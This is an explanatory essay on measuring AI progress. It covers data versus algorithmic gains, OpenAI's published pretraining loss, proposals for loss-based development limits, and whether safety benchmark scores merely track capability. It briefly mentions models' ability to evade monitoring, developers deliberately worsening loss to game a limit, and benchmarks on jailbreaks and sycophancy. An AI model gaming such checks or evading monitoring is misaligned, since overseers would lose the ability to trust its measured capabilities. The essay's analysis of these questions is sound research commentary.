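Test preparation is one part of a broader explanation for falling training costs. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) argues that researchers credit algorithms with gains that came mostly from data. Millidge's main example is Qwen3, which performs far better than Llama 2 despite having nearly the same design and training setup. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 also had large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have prepared it for an exam since birth, and suggests that Llama 2 would probably still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008.

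Developers' spending on training data fits this account. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply this data, each have revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers. But Millidge admits to relying on experience instead of detailed evidence, and proposes settling the question by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute.

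Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran much the same experiment. They took a public model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models using combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains were independent, they would multiply to 44-fold, but changing both together raised efficiency only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. The gains therefore overlap a good deal, and the total can't be divided exactly between data and recipes.

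Their result also depends on the test, which combined ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. Models trained on the Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText, which contains only web pages. Patel and Han think much of the Pile's specialist material did not help with everyday English questions. The order could well have been different on a programming test. Patel and Han also warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text as well.

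Hans Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates algorithmic progress at about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. That is somewhat more than the 1.24-fold a year Patel and Han found for recipes, but well below most estimates of the total. Better data could contribute to the gap between his figure and those higher estimates, but so could methods that help mainly at larger scales.

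Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay, considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of Millidge's case. In distillation, a developer trains a model to imitate a more capable one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, and took 3% of BERT's training compute. Anyone who counted only DistilBERT's own training would see a 33-fold fall in training compute. A developer who can use an existing teacher does save this compute, but training both models took slightly more than training BERT alone.

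Ho thinks that most software progress may come from better data, but is not convinced that the estimates support this. Some studies tried to leave out distilled models and synthetic data, and still found very fast progress. But capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data explains this more easily than methods that only help at larger scales.

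### Real gains on the tasks that people prepared for

If a user needs a model to answer medical questions or solve mathematics problems, it doesn't matter whether the improvement came from an algorithm or from a billion dollars' worth of exercises. Either way, the model does the job with less training compute than before. But the same rate of improvement may not apply to tasks that nobody prepared for.

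In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) measured how much choosing training text to suit particular benchmarks raises scores on those benchmarks and on others. From a large collection of web text, they selected the 20% of documents whose vocabulary best matched seven benchmark tasks. They trained models with 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens from these documents, and others on the same amount of randomly chosen text. Average accuracy on the seven tasks was 59.1% with random text and 61.9% with selected text. On four other tasks, it was 42.6% and 43.4%, a difference within the variation between training runs. Those four tasks were about as close in vocabulary to the seven targets as the targets were to one another, so the gain carried over only weakly even to fairly similar tasks.

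Another way of selecting documents for the same seven tasks raised accuracy on them by about one point and lowered it on the other four by about one and a half points. That loss is also close to the variation between runs, but the method did worse than random selection on those four tasks in all four settings that Kim and colleagues tried. Leaked questions explained little of the benefit from their own method. In a check on a second collection of text, removing documents that overlapped with the benchmarks reduced the gain from 4.1 points to 3.4.

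In the Epoch AI essay, Ho guesses that tuning models to benchmarks adds only a little doubt about fast progress, because models do generalise to some extent. That seems reasonable for an average over many benchmarks and several years, since developers can gain only once from teaching models how to take a multiple-choice test. But the results on MMLU and GSM8K show that more doubt is warranted for a single benchmark over the period when developers began to prepare for it.

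## What does loss on held-out text miss when effort moves to reinforcement learning?

Loss on held-out text misses nearly everything a model learns after pretraining, and that learning accounted for most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. The loss of OpenAI's models on one fixed text barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, while Epoch AI's capability index began rising faster. In 2026 the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall steeply, but the capability indexes kept rising at the same pace as before.

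### The appeal of loss

OpenAI publishes its loss as log-perplexity. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test text, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At those losses, the models typically assign the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

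These losses also measure compression, because a program that predicts a text well can store it in less space. Dividing the loss by the natural logarithm of 2 gives the number of bits needed per token. A million tokens of the test text would take about 1.43 million bits with GPT-3.5 and 1.10 million with the model whose loss is 0.76. Pachocki thinks a model's intelligence comes from training it as a compressor, and that most other techniques are ways of using that intelligence.

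Loss has a floor, since nobody can predict text perfectly, but it saturates much more slowly than an exam score. The podcast CoRecursive recounts a finding from 2020 that test loss falls as a power law in compute, data and model size. With an exponent of 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11%.

Memorised answers are also less of a problem if the text is private. Copies of *Moby-Dick* are all over the web, but OpenAI's test text comes from its own codebase. Outsiders still have to trust OpenAI to keep that code out of its training data.

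Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that the model's team preferred loss to task benchmarks, reasoning that a model that predicts unseen data well has found real structure in it. Kaplan also calls loss "an excellent research tool" and notes that developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Loss is therefore a good measure of effort aimed at pretraining, but not of work on later training. According to OpenAI, even letting a model reason at length before answering does not lower its perplexity. Loss reflects none of the direct benefits of reinforcement learning, though reinforcement learning could still affect it indirectly, for example if a developer used a reasoning model to write training text for the next base model.

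### A flat line and then a steep one

Pachocki's post of 22 November 2026 gave the loss of 13 models trained since GPT-3.5. Two days later, METR fitted two straight segments to the losses of the released models. Cotra and Denain report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model, so the steeper line does not depend on it.

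The first segment covers two quite different periods. At 0.022 a year, a fall of 0.08 takes more than three and a half years, yet the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about that much between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. It then barely fell. The reasoning model o3, released two years after GPT-4, had a loss of 0.902, only about 0.01 lower.

That flat stretch understated what OpenAI could do. GPT-4.5, a larger model that came out shortly before o3, predicted the test text better than o3's base model did, with a loss of 0.876. OpenAI still built some of its strongest reasoning models on bases with higher loss, perhaps because smaller models cost less to run and to train with reinforcement learning.

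METR's chart places each model at its release date. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of 0.904, which suggests that they share a base model or have closely related ones. Each time a developer releases another product built on the same base, the chart gains a point with no improvement in loss. These points accurately show what the developer released, but they are weak evidence of how fast pretraining research was moving.

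Any forecast depends on what caused the break. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities as losses reach about 0.68 to 0.70. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over five months at the recent pace and more than three years at the old one. Between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and the model at 0.76 in 2026, the loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or nearly 0.06 a year. At that average pace, the fall to 0.69 would take about 14 months. If OpenAI spent 2026 catching up on delayed improvements, this average is probably a better guide to the next few years than either the recent pace or the old one.

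Even with an accurate forecast of the loss, we would not know which abilities will come with it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

### Had OpenAI neglected pretraining?

One explanation for the break in METR's chart is that OpenAI got pretraining to work again. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) notes that the break coincides with a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw says it was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Once the company solved the problem, it could apply a backlog of ordinary improvements and use computing power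 it had been unable to use well.

gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders estimate that a very large training run takes three or four months, so there was time for a second one. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

Mowshowitz's reading of the chart supports this account. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, so the first part of the 2026 drop in loss only brought OpenAI's main models to a level the company had already reached in early 2025. But the improvement beyond that level is large, and catching up can explain it only if the backlog was large too.

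If gw is right, OpenAI was trying to scale up pretraining and failing, so "neglect" is only partly the right word. But Raschka recalls that most of the field's attention was on reinforcement learning for reasoning, while pretraining continued as important but boring work. Both could have happened at OpenAI, since a company whose large training runs keep disappointing has a good reason to move people and chips to something that works. Loss figures can't separate failed scaling from reduced effort, though records of staff and computing power might.

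Anthropic's data slightly weaken an explanation based only on OpenAI's history. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a considerably higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2. A sharp drop in loss at a second company could point to a shared cause, such as better methods, more computing power or help from AI systems, but the evidence comes from only one model.

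### Is it just better at code?

OpenAI's test text is computer code, and developers have been giving models more code to learn from. A training mixture better suited to programming could lower the loss on this text without making a model better at predicting other text. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this objection to OpenAI's chart.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against it. Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on three collections of text newer than the models' training data: web pages, code and a miscellaneous set. Losses on the three collections correlated strongly, and the main result hardly changed with the choice of collection.

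This makes it less likely that the code explanation accounts for the whole break, but it does not rule it out for OpenAI. Ivanov's collections each combined three datasets. Correlations between single datasets were sometimes weaker, and OpenAI's codebase is a single, rather unusual source. A strong correlation across models of very different sizes could also arise mainly because large models predict everything better. In that case, a change in the training mixture could still affect code more than prose.

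Measurement problems may also affect the curve. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out set is small, and Ord worries that the curve's shape may be an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its chart may not correct for the change. If a new tokenizer divided the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as before would have a higher loss per token, because the same total loss would be spread over fewer tokens. A loss of 0.91 would become 0.96, enough to cancel two years of progress at METR's slower rate. This could have hidden some improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer change could have created the steep fall of 2026 only if OpenAI had changed tokenizers again, with the opposite effect.

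OpenAI could settle much of this by releasing more data. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute, which would show whether recent models are better because they used more compute or because the methods improved. Losses for the same 13 models on ordinary English would test the code explanation, and losses per character would remove the tokenizer problem. The date each base model finished training would show how much of the flat stretch came from reusing old base models.

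### Equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan's reply for Anthropic on 4 December 2026 compared loss with the company's own capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on the reply, gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
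| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data in its own units, so only the shapes of their loss curves can be compared.

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o, although its loss was 0.028 lower. Ranking these models by loss would put GPT-4.5 first, even though o3 scored 12 points higher.

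Not all 22 points can safely be credited to a general gain in ability from reinforcement learning, because reasoning models also use more computing power on each answer. Capability indexes also lean towards mathematics and programming, while the WeirdML measure from Epoch AI showed no acceleration. Loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, but an index may exaggerate how widely those gains apply.

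Companies may also have made the change in training at different times. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist separates Epoch AI's index by company. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Others attribute Anthropic's change of pace, which METR has also noted, to AI systems helping with research. nostalgebraist suggests it could instead be the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later. The data are sparse, but if this is right, each company sped up once, when it moved its effort, and the two apparent accelerations at the leading edge of the index came from different companies making the same change.

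OpenAI's loss broke from its trend in 2026 while the indexes did not, and the reason is still unclear. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis, published on 5 December, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If an index score depends on both the base model and how much a model gains from writing more before it answers, growth in that gain could have raised the index in 2024 and 2025 while the loss stood still. The index could then have kept a steady pace in 2026 if the base model improved quickly while the gain from longer output grew more slowly. METR published the idea in a research note that has had less review than its usual reports.

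Ivanov estimated how much progress loss leaves out, using the open-weight models. The method predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its base model's loss and its release date:

score = a + b × loss + c × date

The constant c, the yearly gain among models with equal loss, came to 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models gained 13.3 points a year in total, so about 52% of that pace (interval 35% to 75%) would remain if the loss never changed.

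All 19 models were reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, so the estimate leaves out the jump from ordinary models to reasoning models, such as the 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1. The share of progress that loss doesn't capture would probably be larger over a period that included that jump.

### Should developers agree on a limit?

Pachocki proposed common limits based partly on loss. A limit on training compute becomes weaker every year because better methods get more ability out of the same number of operations, while a limit on loss already accounts for better pretraining methods. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz makes this point and considers loss a much better basis for a limit than compute alone, though perhaps not exactly the right one. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, which gives them an earlier warning than a test of the finished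 model.

Kaplan's first objection follows from the table. A limit of 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5, which scored 137, but allowed o3, which scored 149. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, sets out the other two objections.

A developer could easily make its model's loss look worse, for instance by changing how it trains the model, without making the model less capable. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite loss on any text containing one, because it gives the correct token zero probability, yet the model could be arbitrarily capable. A limit on loss would therefore need safeguards against deliberately poor scores. Most safeguards for ordinary benchmarks are designed to catch inflated scores, because developers benefit from doing well on them.

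The remaining objection to a limit is that developers who could not improve pretraining any further would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic's models practise on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

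In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, this objection treats the two stages of training as substitutes. OpenAI's recent history offers some support. If gw is right, technical trouble held back the company's pretraining for about two years. During that time OpenAI turned to reinforcement learning, its models' loss hardly changed, and their index scores rose faster than before. A formal limit could have a similar effect. But large-scale reinforcement learning was new in 2024 and the easiest gains were still available, so a second such period might bring less progress. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge that later training helps it use, which suggests that reinforcement learning will eventually need better base models.

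Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, if the open-weight result applies to the leading companies. That estimate comes from a period when developers were free to work on both stages. Under a limit, progress from the unrestricted stage could speed up as people and chips moved to it, or slow down as fixed base models became an obstacle. Ivanov is unsure whether the result would hold in that case, and thinks even halving the pace might be worthwhile.

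Developers could also keep improving their pretraining methods while the limit was in force, without using the improvements in a full-sized model. The loss could then drop abruptly once the limit moved. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) mentions this as a second problem that Anthropic raised.

Kaplan proposes tracking three things alongside loss: the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Measuring finished models would have shown the difference between GPT-4.5 and o3. But it would also bring back the problem of test preparation, because developers can train for the benchmarks in a capability index much more easily than for private text their models have never seen.

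## What happens to abilities that developers are not working on?

Abilities that nobody is working on probably keep improving as models get bigger. There is much less evidence that they also gain from training aimed at other skills. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, but this could be due either to strong spillover between skills or to developers working on every popular benchmark at once.

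### One factor behind many scores

Charles Spearman found a similar pattern in people in 1904, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) recounts. He observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain it. Researchers now usually measure the pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between test-takers. This sum is the first component, and in people it typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the total variation. The second component accounts for as much as possible of the variation that remains.

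*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied the method to 77 language models and eight benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%. The first was a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third emphasised mainly programming.

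Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published after Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, describes the same analysis on the newer and more varied benchmarks behind Epoch AI's capability index. The first component accounted for about half the variation. The two analyses used different models and tests, so the drop from 80% does not show that the common factor had weakened. Many models also lacked scores on some of the tests. Epoch AI estimated these from the scores of similar models, which may have made the results look more uniform than they are.

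### The same pattern without any spillover

A large first component is mostly another way of saying that scores on different benchmarks have high correlations. Suppose there are K benchmarks, and every pair has the same correlation r, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The first component then accounts for this share of the variation:

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With four benchmarks and a correlation of 0.90, the share is 92.5%. Krakauer reports an average correlation of 0.90 and a share of 92% for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024.

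High correlations between benchmarks can arise without spillover. In an invented example, developers work separately on four skills, and the work on each adds 10 points a year to one benchmark and nothing to the others. Each model's scores also vary at random, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If a researcher compares models released evenly over four years, the correlation between any two benchmarks is about 0.84, and the first component accounts for 88% of the variation. If the models all come from a single year, the correlation is 0.25 and the first component accounts for 44%. The common factor looks twice as large over four years only because newer models are better at everything developers worked on.

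Real data have this problem too. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and warns that a wide range of release dates raises such correlations. METR's time-horizon results, for example, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would put those two models in the same order. Krakauer adds that developers optimise their models for known benchmarks, which has no equivalent when people are tested.

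The Epoch AI essay describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores look about the same in both worlds, so it is hard to tell from them which one we are in. When safety scores rise along with capability scores, it is similarly hard to tell whether they share an underlying cause or developers worked on each separately.

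A neglected ability keeps improving in the deep world but stops improving in the contingent world. Developers spend heavily on specialised training data, including reinforcement learning environments for particular industries. This is some evidence for the contingent world, because much of that spending would be unnecessary if training on some tasks greatly improved performance on others. But developers might buy specialised data even if training on it also helped with other tasks.

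Ruan and colleagues' results for individual model families provide better evidence of spillover, because the models in a family differ mainly in size. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, even for StarCoder, a family trained on computer code. Developers don't have to do extra work on common-sense questions to make a larger model in the same family, so the rise across many benchmarks comes from scale.

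That finding concerns pretraining, and it does not show that reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming improves other abilities. Krakauer's later figures weakly suggest that it may improve them less than pretraining does. From September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, the first component's share of the variation on the same four benchmarks fell to 64%. But this figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer says the data are insufficient to confirm a second factor. With four models, the first component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. Saturation could also have caused part of the fall, because when models score near a benchmark's maximum, the differences between them are mostly noise.

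### Where models depart from their general score

If developers choose which abilities to work on, their models should have different strengths. Epoch AI's second component fits this expectation. It has positive weights on tests of multi-step work, such as operating a computer, and negative weights on two vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

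Epoch AI connects this to Anthropic's focus on agentic coding, in which a model carries out a programming job over many steps. Without similar investment in advanced mathematics, its models were not exceptional there. If so, spillover from coding to mathematics was limited. However, the second component was only borderline significant compared with random data, and the Claude models at the top of the list date from 2024 and 2025.

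In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI looked for the same unevenness in individual scores. The method behind its index predicts each model's score on each benchmark from the model's general capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and Epoch AI compared these predictions with the actual scores. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which includes images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

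Epoch AI calls this weak evidence that Anthropic had optimised its models more for code and less for images, and that Google had done the reverse. That caution seems right because the residuals measure results rather than developers' effort. Such departures from the predictions were also exceptions. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, predictions based on a single general score accounted for an average of 81% of the variation.

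Residuals can show that one developer's models lag behind others on a task, but they don't reliably show when the whole industry has neglected it. If nobody works on a task, every model scores badly on it, and the method will treat the benchmark as difficult. The residuals could then all be close to zero. To notice the problem, a researcher needs a comparison from outside the set of models, such as how easily people do the task.

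### Easy questions that models still get wrong

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Humanity's First Exam*, using 544 questions that people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on them repeatedly.

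| Measure | Result for the five best models |
|---|---|
| Correct on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Families solved when repeated tries are allowed | 100% |
| Families solved on every try and every variant | 85.8% on average (80.5% to 92.4%) |

A model that scores below 100% on single answers will score lower when it must give a long run of correct ones. A model that erred at random on 3% of its answers would get 16 in a row right, enough for four tries at each of four variants, only 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that, which suggests that their errors cluster in certain families. They could solve every family at least some of the time, so their main weakness is reliability.

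Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those questions than with text. However, 58% of the exam's questions (316 of 544) include an image, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. If all the perception errors came from those questions, then a question with an image produced about twice as many wrong answers as a question without one. That difference is considerable, but smaller than the 73% figure alone suggests. The most common perception errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

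Kelly and colleagues began by studying mistakes that people had shared widely on social media. They then wrote new questions, and kept one as the seed of a family only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The failure also had to look absurd for a model otherwise so capable. The questions are therefore not a random sample of all easy questions.

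The exam therefore does not measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Questions that the five models always answered correctly would be just as easy for people, but none of them could have been used as seeds. The exam shows that weaknesses exist and roughly where they are, but it overstates how common they are.

The selection also affects comparisons over time. With 20 tries in all, some questions will pass the filter only because of random errors. If each of the five models made random errors on 3% of its answers to a question, there would be a 46% chance of at least one failure. The same models will do better on such questions when retested, without having improved. A newer model with the same true error rate will also tend to look better than the older ones did during selection. A fair comparison uses every model's score on the finished exam.

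*HumanSightBench* (2026), another benchmark from November, reduces the worry that models seemed weak at visual tasks because the questions had been selected to make them fail. It contains 2,876 short questions about images, in seven categories. The questions were checked to confirm that people could answer them, and how models did was not considered. Models still had consistent weaknesses and did worse than people on these easy tasks.

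The First Exam doesn't record how much effort developers have put into vision, so it is harder to tell whether they have neglected it or worked on it without much success. Developers now have a reason to work on these failures, because the exam has a public leaderboard and Google is running a public contest until 15 December 2026 to find more everyday questions that models get wrong. A quick rise in reliability on the unpublished questions would point to neglect, as the early progress in the NanoGPT speedrun did.

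### Abilities that got worse

A neglected ability can decline, but well-documented cases are rare. The clearest admission came from Sam Altman, who said at a meeting with developers in late January 2026 that OpenAI had "screwed up" GPT-5.2's writing quality (Tech Newsday, *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2's writing quality was "screwed up" by OpenAI*, 2026). Search Engine Journal points out that OpenAI had promoted GPT-4.5 partly for its writing, while its announcement of GPT-5.2 emphasized spreadsheets, presentations, coding and tool use.

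The evidence for the decline is that users complained the prose was "unwieldy" and "hard to read", and Altman agreed. There is no score from a fixed writing test. It is also unclear whether OpenAI lost an ability it once had. Part of the difference in prose could come from GPT-4.5's base model, which was unusually good at predicting text, rather than from a lack of later work on writing. Altman hoped that later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5. If the writing recovered quickly once OpenAI returned to the problem, that would support Altman's explanation.

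*Debunking the Chessboard* tested several older GPT models against chess programs. The model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continues a text, played at about 1750 Elo, roughly the level of a good club player, although it attempted an illegal move in 16% of games. The chat models, including the newer and generally more capable ChatGPT-4, were much less dependable. The article attributes this to the training that turns a model into a chat assistant.

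Later experiments make this explanation doubtful. *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024) describes tests by the blogger Dynomight, who also found that most language models played terribly while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well. Dynomight suspected that the chat format caused the poor play. A list of chess moves is a natural text to continue, and rewriting the problem as a conversation makes the answers much worse. With a carefully designed prompt, GPT-4o played almost as well as the older model. GPT-4o evidently still had much of the ability, but a tester who used only the ordinary chat format would have recorded it as lost.

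## Do higher safety scores reflect safety work or general capability?

Spillover can raise safety scores as well as capability scores. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared dozens of language models and found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they examined rose strongly with general capability. A developer might improve those scores just by training a larger model. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. On the other benchmarks, more capable models did little better, and on some they did much worse.

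### Correlating safety scores with capability

The main analysis covered 26 chat models with between 0.5 billion and 180 billion parameters. Ren and colleagues collected each model's results on 12 standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then calculated the first principal component, the same kind of common factor that Ruan and colleagues found, and used its weights to give each model a single score:

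capability of model i = Σⱼ wⱼ × zᵢⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the rescaled result of model i on benchmark j, and wⱼ is the weight of that benchmark in the component. The component accounted for 71% of the variation. Scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

Next, they adjusted the scores on every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, and calculated each benchmark's Spearman correlation with capability. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings of the same models. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.815 between math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. They treat any correlation below 0.40 as low.

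| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Rejecting common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Making similar decisions about people from different groups | 0.33 |
| RuLES Red Team | Keeping to rules when a user tries to get round them | 0.16 |
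| HarmBench, direct requests | Not carrying out harmful requests | −0.18 |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.81 to −0.88 |

With only 26 models, a correlation must be above about 0.39 or below about −0.39 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, so the order of the middle rows means little.

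TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of false beliefs. Researchers often used it to study truthfulness and deception, but its scores correlated with capability as strongly as the two mathematics exams did with each other. The multiple-choice version seems to have measured mostly how much a model knew. When models wrote their own answers, the correlation was 0.73 if answers had to be both truthful and informative, but only 0.33 if they just had to be truthful. A model can give a truthful answer without knowing anything by replying "I have no comment".

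WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and a wrong answer counts as safe. More capable models tend to answer more of these questions correctly, so a strong negative correlation between capability and safety scores is almost inevitable. Capability predicts WMDP scores about as well as it predicts TruthfulQA scores, but making a model more capable in general can improve only its TruthfulQA score. To improve a WMDP score, a developer has to remove or suppress the dangerous knowledge.

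The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. One common measure of this, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. For a model that always reports confidence c and is right a fraction a of the time, it equals

Brier score = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

and lower is better. Only the first term measures calibration. Take a model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated and its Brier score is 0.24. Another model is right 95% of the time but reports 80% confidence, which is poor calibration, yet its Brier score is 0.07. Across the chat models, Brier scores on MMLU had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. A measure that kept only the calibration term had a correlation of 0.20.

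### Should safety researchers leave correlated problems alone?

Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that researchers design benchmarks for which this correlation is low. They also want developers to claim better safety only when safety has improved by more than the usual gain from capability. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) gives the reasoning. Developers have every reason to keep making models more capable, so problems that shrink with capability will shrink anyway. Safety researchers should spend their limited time and computing power on the problems that will remain.

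This advice is about where extra work does the most good, and a property that correlates with capability can still matter a great deal. A patient who asks a chatbot about a drug needs a true answer whether the truthfulness came from a safety team or a larger training run. Greater capability may also improve the property too slowly. A correlation of 0.81 describes the order of the models and would be the same if the best one rejected 50% of misconceptions or 99%. In reply to the post, nostalgebraist argued that what matters for safetywashing is how much a score rises with capability, which correlation does not measure, and adamk largely agreed. If weak and strong models score about the same, a successful safety technique could still stand out, even on a benchmark with a high correlation.

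A high correlation may also mean that the benchmark is a poor test of the property. TruthfulQA's result is a good reason to build a better test of honesty, but it does little to justify stopping work on honesty. A low correlation doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is good either, since random scores would have a correlation of about zero.

Safety work can also raise capability, which makes its effect on safety scores harder to measure. Suppose that a model's capability score rises by 2 units, and that each unit usually comes with 5 more points on a safety benchmark. If the safety score rises by 14 points, the capability gain predicts 10 of them and leaves 4 unexplained. But perhaps the developer removed false statements from the training data, and this raised both scores. Subtracting the 10 points would then leave out part of the safety work's effect.

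adamk and colleagues would welcome techniques of this kind. Their ideal is a way of training that ties as many safety properties as possible to capability, so that safety improves automatically as models do. If researchers succeeded, correlations would rise and more safety benchmarks would look like capability benchmarks. A rule that favoured low correlations without asking how they arose would count that success as a failure.

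### Did capability cause the higher scores?

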